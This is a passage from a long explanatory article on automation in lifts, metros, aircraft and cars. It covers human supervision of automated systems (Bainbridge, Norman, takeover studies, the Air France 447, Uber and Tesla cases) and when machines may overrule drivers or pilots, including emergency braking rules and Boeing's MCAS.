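Weber explains that machines could guide ships and aircraft long before cars because at sea and in the air there are no children to run out, no traffic lights, and far fewer fragile things close by. A lift's surroundings are even simpler, since it moves along one line in a closed shaft and the only obstacles are at the doors. A metro's are nearly as simple if nobody can get onto the track.

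A lift or train that develops a fault can usually stop and wait for help, even if the wait is unpleasant. An aircraft in flight has to keep going until it reaches a runway, and a person or machine has to get it there with whatever still works. This difference helps explain why airliners still have pilots while some metros run without drivers, even though the sky is open and autopilots are over a century old. EASA's list of missing equipment is mostly about flying with faults, and very little of it concerns normal flight.

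Automation removed jobs at different speeds in lifts, trains and aircraft. Lift attendants began losing their jobs in large numbers about sixty years after the first push-button lifts, and most of the jobs then disappeared within a generation. Metros have had driverless lines for over forty years, but most of their track is still run with drivers. Airliner flight crews shrank from five people to two in about forty years and have stayed at two since.

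### Who had chosen the destination?

The drivers in the earlier sections mostly decided where they were going. Few of the operators here ever did:

| Machine | Who chooses the destination | Who chooses the route or the order of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The airline | The airline's dispatcher and the captain, with air traffic control |
| Metro train | The planners of the line and timetable | Planners and signal controllers |
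| Lift with an attendant | The passenger | The attendant |
| Push-button lift | The passenger | The machine, in floor order |
| Lift with destination dispatch | The passenger, within what the building allows | The machine, which also picks the car |

Wiley Post chose to fly round the world and planned his own route, whereas an airline captain flies to the city on the roster. The captain has some real strategic power, since he or she can refuse a flight or divert to another airport, but it is mainly for when something goes wrong. A metro driver has even less choice, because the track and points determine where the train goes. When a machine takes over the driving on such a line, the same planners still choose the destination.

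Airline and train passengers also choose where to go, but only from a published list of flights or stations. If the timetable has no train at two in the morning, a human driver could not provide one. Lift passengers are the closest to motorists, because a lift moves only when someone requests it. Automation still let them choose the floor but took over smaller decisions, such as which car to board and who gets out first.

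## How well do people supervise a machine that does most of the work?

A pilot using autopilot or a driver using adaptive cruise control has to notice a failure and take over, sometimes within seconds, after a long period without having to intervene.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why this is hard comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants whose operators sat in a control room and watched automatic equipment. Her argument goes roughly like this:

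1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, plus the job of watching for faults.
2. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong and the plant is behaving oddly, so the job then calls for more skill than usual.
3. Skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy corrections.
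4. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who has to act at once doesn't have that time.
5. Watching is itself a task people do badly. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

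Alarms can monitor the machine in a person's place, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A person also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer works faster and weighs more factors than the person can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

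She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on simulators. At one automated plant she knew of, operators already switched the process to manual at night on their own initiative, unless managers were there to stop them. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

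Bainbridge based her paper on other people's studies, without running an experiment of her own. The half-hour limit also comes from tasks much duller than driving, since drivers have traffic and bends to watch.

### Norman's reply

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted that automation left crews out of touch, but he blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation. He made this argument in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), which the Royal Society published in 1990.

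In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In 1987, another autopilot quietly held an airliner level while fuel poured out of one wing. The crew found out because the flight engineer mentioned an odd gauge reading.

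Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. A first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." Norman wanted automatic equipment to pass on that kind of information. He thought the autopilots of the time were capable enough to hide a problem but not capable enough to deal with it or report it, and that designers should make them either less capable or more so.

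People can fail in the same way, as Norman recognised. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain was incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not notice because the captain rarely answered him. United Airlines had tested similar situations in a simulator, with captains pretending to be subtly incapacitated, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Since no automation was involved, Norman took this as proof that the problem was a lack of interaction. It also suggests that people supervise other people badly, so handing control to a colleague who communicates more would not fully solve the problem.

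The two accounts overlap, since Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it. They differ most over the remedy. With better feedback, the China Airlines crew would have learned of the engine problem sooner, but feedback doesn't keep people in practice. Norman also conceded that nobody yet knew how to give such feedback well. Cockpits already had too many alarms, each with its own simple threshold.

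### Which skills fade?

The writer Nicholas Carr brought the argument about practice to a general audience in his book *The Glass Cage* (2014). He argued that people acquire and keep skills by doing difficult work, so they stop learning when software removes the difficulty. One of his examples is an experiment by Matthew Ebbatson, who asked 66 airline pilots to land a simulated Boeing 737 with a failed engine. Pilots who had flown more by hand in the previous two months controlled the aircraft better.

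Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and his colleagues reported a more mixed result the same year. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that most could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, even with little recent practice. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that hand flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Both studies were small, but together they suggest that pilots may need to practise more than moving the controls.

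### When the help stops

Eighteen laboratory experiments, most of them with student volunteers, compared people's performance with more and less automatic help. Some also made the automation break down, so that the volunteers had to do the task by hand. The more automated the help, the better people tended to perform while it worked, and the worse they tended to perform after it broke down. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely one ranking follows another on a scale from −1 to +1, averaged +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down (from nine experiments).

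The contrast was sharper in experiments where the more automated version also chose or carried out an action, instead of only gathering and interpreting information. The averages there were +0.68 and −0.90, though the second appears to come from only two experiments. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, not its size. If the pattern holds on the road, adaptive cruise control with lane centring is one of the riskier kinds of automation, because it both chooses and makes steering and speed corrections.

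Drivers need time to take over from an automated system. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when a sound or vibration prompted them. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing another task that needed their eyes. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 60 metres during a two-second delay.

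Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a longer average takeover time had a wider spread of times. The slowest drivers may therefore need much longer than the average. People in these experiments knew they were in a study, and many had practised a takeover minutes earlier, whereas an owner on the daily commute may not have done one for months.

### What drivers do with spare attention

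Automation could help people watch the road by relieving them of other work. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, reports that drivers became less aware of their surroundings with either system if they did something else at the same time. The reviewers expected this to happen more often with high automation, because drivers with only adaptive cruise control must still steer.

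Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare ordinary driving with supervising a Level 2 system. Drivers' mental workload was about the same in both, on average, but they were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on.

The individual studies disagree. In one project that recorded everyday driving, a group of 30 people did more non-driving tasks with their hands and eyes when Level 2 was on, while another group of 120 did not. Time at the wheel may matter. In a simulator experiment, 48 drivers reacted no more slowly with Level 2 overall, but their reactions slowed after 40 minutes. That is close to Bainbridge's half-hour, though a single experiment can't establish a general limit.

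Habits can also change over weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, lent people cars for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers of a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Few people do that when they are steering, so even a small amount of hands-off driving can produce a large ratio. Adaptive cruise control alone had a weaker effect.

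Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, extended the Volvo trial to 29 people in three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more with the system on. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted from the beginning, for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system. Volvo's software and the way the researchers recruited people changed between groups, so the trial can't show why the groups differed.

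Rowsome's wariness in 1958 may not carry over to these systems, since he still had to steer.

### Do partly automated cars crash less?

Distraction matters less if the machine prevents more crashes than the inattentive driver causes. IIHS (2024) looked for such a benefit in insurance claims and police reports for Nissans and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2019. At first sight, the Nissan Rogue seemed to show one:

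| Equipment on the Rogue | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with cars without crash-avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

In the police-report study, *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Jessica Cicchino then checked where the benefit appeared. The difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom switch on lane centring and automatic following, as on motorways, where people use them. If these features were preventing crashes, it should have been greatest on motorways. The difference was also greatest after dark, and Rogues with the Level 2 system were more likely to have better headlights. The headlights, or the kind of people who buy the better-equipped car, could explain much of the difference.

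On the BMWs, the Level 2 system had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes. Insurance claims showed no significant extra benefit from Level 2 on either make. BMWs with both adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, however, had 25 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, compared with 13 per cent fewer for those with emergency braking but no adaptive cruise control.

Neither set of records shows whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars are now old. The data therefore don't rule out a modest benefit, particularly from newer systems, nor do they show that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous. The evidence of a benefit is much clearer for emergency braking, which leaves the driving to the driver and intervenes only at the last moment.

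### Air France 447: taking over without practice

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and a pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

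The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. The speed readings had returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. This closely matches Bainbridge's prediction that people would have to take over suddenly, in unusual conditions, without practice at that particular task.

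Norman's argument also applies. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing.

The accident provides little evidence about whether people can stay attentive, because both co-pilots were awake and at the controls when the autopilot disconnected. The loss of airspeed readings did not make a crash inevitable, since other crews had lost theirs in much the same way and flown on safely.

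### Tempe: a paid supervisor looks away

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, and Uber employed the woman behind the wheel to watch it and step in when necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report:

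- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The car's sensors detected Herzberg, about 110 metres away. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path.
- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognised that a collision was coming. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms.
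- **0.2 seconds:** The car sounded an alert and began to slow down.

The operator had been looking down at a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency.

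The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked recordings from the camera facing the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

The case shows that pay and explicit instructions are not enough to keep a supervisor watching. The NTSB investigated this drive because somebody died, so the case is no guide to how often supervisors fail. The car was also an unfinished prototype, which needed closer supervision than a car sold to the public should need.

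### Tesla's Autopilot: a pattern across many drivers

The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It widened the inquiry a year later and closed it in April 2024, after examining hundreds of crashes in detail.

In 211 of the Tesla crashes NHTSA reviewed, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least slow down for. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. It judged that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for how much the system let drivers do.

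In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add stronger warnings through a software update. Cars with the update continued to crash, and when NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. It has since investigated Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires a driver to supervise it. It opened an inquiry in October 2024 into crashes in poor visibility, and another a year later, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

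The Autopilot investigation is better evidence about ordinary supervision than a single accident, because it found the same failure in many drivers. But it can't show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less common. Working that out would require complete crash records and the number of miles driven with and without Autopilot on similar roads. Tesla's records mostly covered severe crashes, in which safety devices such as airbags had gone off.

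### Watching the driver

One response is to have the car check that the driver is paying attention. Early systems measured turning force on the steering wheel, which showed only that something was pushing it. Newer ones use a camera to follow the driver's head or eyes.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 14 people new to Autopilot who drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with the system on, they set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

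The drivers soon learned the timing of the warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of warnings that reached the next stage fell by 64 per cent. Drivers were nudging the wheel in time to stop the alarm, then taking their hands off again sooner. They also looked away from the road more often around the warnings as the month went on. They had learned to respond to the reminders without paying more attention to the road, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without reading the dials.

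IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reported that one of 14 systems was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. A camera is harder to fool than a steering sensor, but it can confirm only where the driver's eyes are pointing.

Another approach keeps the driver physically involved. Some lane-centring systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver steer along with them. Drivers used to the second kind are more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in awkward situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Letting drivers steer is close to Bainbridge's advice to keep some of the work manual, though greater willingness to steer does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

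### Skipping the shared stage

In 2012 Google's self-driving car project lent cars to employees for motorway commuting. They had to promise to watch the road at all times, and they knew that cameras were recording them. In a 2015 account, Google described one employee who turned round at 65 mph to look on the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, said that another tester had fallen asleep.

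Google gave up on a motorway system that drivers would supervise because of a handful of incidents in the trial, even though the system worked and the company had a commercial reason to sell it. It set out instead to build a car that would never need a passenger to take over. Google published no counts from the trial, so the evidence is limited to those incidents.

Norman took a similar view of cars in a later essay, writing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". He criticised state laws that required a trained driver to sit ready in an automated test car. Waymo removed shared control from its product first, and still used such drivers while it developed its software. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the company's driverless taxis have since had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting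 the kinds of crash that people usually report to the police.

### Where Level 3 stands

Level 3 cars fall between these two responses. They let the driver stop watching the road, which removes the vigilance problem, but the driver may still have to take over suddenly. Manufacturers have therefore limited the systems to easy conditions.

Honda leased 100 cars with a Level 3 traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. Drive Pilot worked on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h, a limit Mercedes later raised to 95 km/h in Germany. BMW introduced a similar system for slow motorway traffic in Germany in 2024.

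Drive Pilot gives the driver ten seconds to respond before it stops the car. At 95 km/h the car covers about 260 metres in that time. Ten seconds is ample time to put down a phone and take the wheel, but it is far less than the quarter of an hour that Bainbridge's operators might spend getting a feel for a chemical plant, which is much more complex than a motorway lane.

Few people have bought these systems. According to press reports in January 2026, Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs, and concentrating on a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. General Motors still plans to let drivers look away from the road on motorways, starting with an electric Cadillac in 2028.

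## When may the machine overrule the person?

Final authority is the power to decide whose command takes effect when the person's and the machine's conflict. It depends little on how much of the work the machine does. An autopilot may fly for hours, but the captain can normally disconnect it by pressing a button. Anti-lock brakes work for a few seconds a year, but the driver cannot make them lock a wheel by pressing the pedal harder. SAE International does not count such brief interventions in its levels of driving automation, so a Level 0 car can overrule its driver more firmly than a Level 2 system does.

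### Brakes that reinterpret the pedal

A tyre brakes best when it turns slightly slower than the car is moving. The difference is called slip:

*slip = (car's speed − wheel's speed) / car's speed*.

On a dry road, grip usually peaks at a slip of 10 to 20 per cent. At 100 per cent the wheel has locked, and the car slides on in much the same direction whichever way the driver steers. Anti-lock brakes prevent this with a fast feedback loop:

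1. A sensor measures how fast each wheel is turning.
2. A computer watches for a wheel that slows faster than the whole car could. A car can lose about 10 metres per second of speed every second, so a wheel losing 30 is about to lock.
3. Valves hold the pressure in that wheel's brake steady, or release some of it, even though the driver's foot is still pressing.
4. The wheel picks up speed, the pressure returns, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

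Electronic stability control uses the same valves to keep the car pointing where the driver steers. It works out how fast the car should be turning from the angle of the front wheels, roughly by

*turning rate = speed × wheel angle / distance between the axles*.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with its front wheels turned 0.027 radians (about 1.5 degrees) and its axles 2.7 metres apart, should turn at 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) per second. If a gyroscope measures only 7 degrees per second, the car is running wide, and the stability control system typically brakes the inside rear wheel to pull the nose into the bend. If it measures 16 degrees per second, the tail is swinging out, and braking the outside front wheel straightens the car. The system can also cut engine power. A driver could not brake a single wheel, because a car has only one brake pedal for all four.

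In a modern car, the driver still chooses to stop or turn, but a computer decides how each brake responds. Donald Norman wrote in *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), a column for the magazine *Interactions*, that these brakes act "according to what the designer has decided are the driver's intentions".

Designers can guess wrong about what a driver wants. In the talk *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*, Norman pointed out that some professional drivers skid round bends on purpose, and stability control counteracts the skid. He added that Porsche let drivers switch the system off, but it silently came back on if they braked too sharply. He also discussed brake assist, which was designed for the many people who brake too gently in an emergency. It applies the brakes fully when the driver presses the pedal quickly, even if the driver didn't want maximum braking.

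### Two similar systems with different results

Anti-lock brakes did less for safety than engineers had hoped. In a long-term evaluation published in 2009, NHTSA found that they reduced crashes overall by 6 per cent in cars and 8 per cent in light trucks, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Cars with anti-lock brakes hit fewer pedestrians and, on wet roads, fewer other vehicles, but they had more fatal run-off-road crashes. Nobody has fully explained the increase. Drivers may also have offset some of the benefit by driving faster. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers of cabs with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and had about as many accidents as drivers of cabs without them.

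Stability control did much better. IIHS estimated in 2010 that it cut the risk of a fatal crash by a third, and of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half. *Partially Automated Driving*, a guide from the World Road Association (PIARC), notes that Australia, the United States and Europe all made it compulsory on certain types of vehicle. The United States required it on all new light vehicles from September 2011, and the European Union on all new cars from November 2014. Anti-lock brakes became universal partly because European carmakers promised to fit them from 2004, and partly because stability control needs most of the same equipment.

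The American standard for stability control allows carmakers to fit an off switch, as long as the system comes back on the next time the driver starts the car. Drivers stuck in snow sometimes need the wheels to spin, which the system would prevent.

### Braking without being asked

Automatic emergency braking goes further, because it can brake when the driver hasn't touched the pedal. It uses radar or cameras to track whatever is ahead, much as adaptive cruise control does. The system warns the driver and then brakes. If the driver is already braking, it can add force, according to NHTSA.

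Suppose a car at 45 mph approaches a stationary one and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before the brakes come on, and so must notice the danger at least 55 metres away. The machine can leave the driver in control until well after that point and still prevent the crash.

But the driver might be about to steer round the obstacle. For a stationary obstacle,

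*last moment to brake = speed / (2 × deceleration)*,

measured in seconds before the impact. Moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 25 mph the last moment to brake comes 0.7 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to swerve, so the machine loses nothing by waiting. At 62 mph the last moment to brake comes 1.7 seconds before impact. A system that has to stop the car completely must then brake while an alert driver could still steer clear, and some of those interventions will be unnecessary.

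The best evidence of the benefit comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. To allow for differences in how much people drive, the analysts compared the crashes each feature should prevent with crashes it should not affect.

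| Feature fitted to the car | Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Running into the vehicle in front | 49.1% |
| Emergency braking | The same, with moderate or worse injuries | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Single car leaving the road | No significant change |
| Lane warning plus corrective steering | Single car leaving the road | 5.3% |

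The last two rows suggest that acting works better than warning, though the difference is small. Carmakers supplied the data and helped to direct the study, but the main effect is close in size to what IIHS found in its own work on the Nissan Rogue. The records show which cars had a feature but not whether it was on, so the results understate the effect of emergency braking when drivers leave it on. The systems are also improving. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, on an earlier study by the same partnership, puts the reduction at 46 per cent for 2015–2017 models and 52 per cent for 2021–2023 models.

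### The American rule and the missing switch

In May 2024 NHTSA made automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. It projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Nearly all new cars already had some form of the system, so the rule mainly raises the standard. The system must brake for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. On a test track, the car must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

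NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) also forbids a control whose only purpose is to switch emergency braking off, with an exception for law enforcement. Carmakers objected that drivers may need to switch it off on racetracks, in parades, off-road, or when a kayak on the roof hangs over the sensors. NHTSA answered that a well-designed system would detect such equipment and deactivate itself, and that choosing a mode such as towing could still turn the braking off as a side effect.

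Volkswagen offered data from Europe, where the rules allow an off switch. In a sample of more than 30,000 cars, drivers of about 60 (0.2 per cent) had switched the system off more than ten times, and drivers had switched it off on fewer than one trip in 20,000. Volkswagen concluded that a switch would do little harm. The figures also suggest that few drivers would miss the switch if it were absent. NHTSA rejected the comparison because American roads and driving habits differ from European ones, but it gave no American figures.

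The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal, which is open for public comment, although the agency's press release is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA reported that 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light, and asked for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay" in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

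False braking worries truck drivers most. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports that NHTSA has been investigating Freightliner trucks since 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the road. Some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after a false activation. Eighteen complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens, and the magazine speaks for an industry that opposes the mandate, but an 80,000-pound truck can do a lot of damage by stopping when the road is clear.

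### The car that would not start

All of these systems step in when something is already going wrong, but the seat-belt interlock of 1974 overruled a choice the driver had made in a parked car. Under a federal safety standard, new cars without airbags or other automatic protection could not start unless the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. A sensor in each seat detected weight, and the starter worked only if the belt was fastened after somebody sat down, so owners could not get around the interlock by leaving the belt buckled.

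The seat-belt interlock did get people to wear belts. Leon Robertson, a researcher at IIHS, observed drivers in several American cities and found nearly 60 per cent belted in cars with the interlock, compared with under 30 per cent in 1973 models that only buzzed and showed a light. But a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting. Many owners had the system disconnected, and others wrote to Congress. In October 1974, about a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks and limited any compulsory buzzer to eight seconds.

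Congress lifted the limit on buzzers in 2012, but NHTSA still cannot require an interlock. Its latest rule, from early 2025, requires only warnings, and the agency has eased the timetable for those at the industry's request, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

### A speed limit the driver can ignore

Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) points out that the European law behind compulsory emergency braking also brought in anti-speeding technology. This is intelligent speed assistance, which the EU has required on new types of car since July 2022 and on every new car since July 2024. People often describe it as a speed limiter. The regulation in fact requires the following:

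- The car must find out the current limit from road signs, map data or signals from the roadside.
- When the driver exceeds it, the car must give feedback. The carmaker can choose a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or an automatic reduction in speed.
- The system must not prevent the driver from going faster than the limit. If the pedal pushes back or the car slows itself, the driver overrides it by pressing the accelerator further.
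- The driver must be able to switch the system off, but it comes back on each time the car starts.

Ralph Teetor's 1950 pedal resisted the driver's foot in the same way, but the driver chose the speed. Under the EU rule, the road authority sets the limit, and the driver can only overrule it or turn off the reminder. A driver who dislikes the sound has to turn it off on every trip. This pressure is mild, but it avoids the interlock's mistake of leaving people stuck. It also reduces the harm from errors, because the driver can keep going at the same speed if the camera reads a 30 mph sign on a side road while the car is on a faster one.

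### Hard limits and soft limits in the air

Aircraft makers have argued about final authority for longer than carmakers. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has no mechanical link between the pilot's sidestick and most of the control surfaces. Instead, computers calculate how far to move the surfaces when the pilot moves the stick. Airbus programmed in hard limits that the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally. Boeing chose soft limits, which the pilot can override, for its own computer-controlled airliner, the 777.

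| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep bank | Stops at 67 degrees | Control wheel pushes back beyond 35 degrees |
| Near a stall | Computer stops the nose from rising further | Control column gets harder to pull |
| Hard pull-up | Stops at 2.5 times normal gravity (2.5 g) | No such limit |

Airbus's limits on bank angle and load are consistent with each other. In a level turn, the load on the aircraft is 1/cos(bank angle), which reaches 2.5 g at about 66 degrees.

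Airbus argues that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back at once and get close to the aircraft's best climb, without judging how hard to pull. Boeing's supporters answer that a crew may need to exceed a limit to survive. They often cite the China Airlines 747 that rolled and dived in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g in the recovery, which bent the aircraft, but they landed safely. An Airbus would have blocked that pull, but its limits might also have prevented the roll that led to the dive, so the case does not settle the argument.

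Hard limits also depend on measurements. Air France 447 lost its protection against stalling when its airspeed readings failed. A Qantas A330 had a worse fault in 2008. According to Australia's transport safety investigators, one of its units sent short bursts of false data about the angle at which the wings met the air. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pitched the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

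Norman mentioned a simpler lock that stops pilots from using the engines' thrust reversers until the landing gear registers that the aircraft is on the ground, because reversing the engines in flight could be catastrophic. At Warsaw in 1993, a Lufthansa A320 touched down on one wheel on a wet runway. The braking systems did not engage until the other side settled about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

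### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 is an older design in which cables connect the pilots' controls to the aircraft. For the MAX version, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

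Boeing's first version of MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees and needed two different signals to start. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and made it rely on a single angle sensor at a time. Each activation pushed the nose down for a little over nine seconds. The pilot could stop it with a thumb switch, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the tail from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS and did not describe the software in the pilots' manuals.

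On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the lack of information in the manuals and a mistake in calibrating the sensor. The day before the crash, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and flown on to their destination.

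After the first crash, Boeing told pilots about that remedy. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 tried it on 10 March 2019, when their own sensor failed shortly after take-off. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air kept them from turning the tail back with the hand wheel. They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people died. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed but argued that the crew's handling of engine power and trim also contributed.

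The NTSB had already criticised the assumption behind the design in 2019. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the tail moving by itself, but not with the stall warning and other alarms that a bad sensor would also set off. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee also blamed weak oversight by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

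The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with three main changes to MCAS. The system now compares two sensors and stops working if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each steep manoeuvre instead of repeatedly. And it can never push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

### When is it right to let the machine win?

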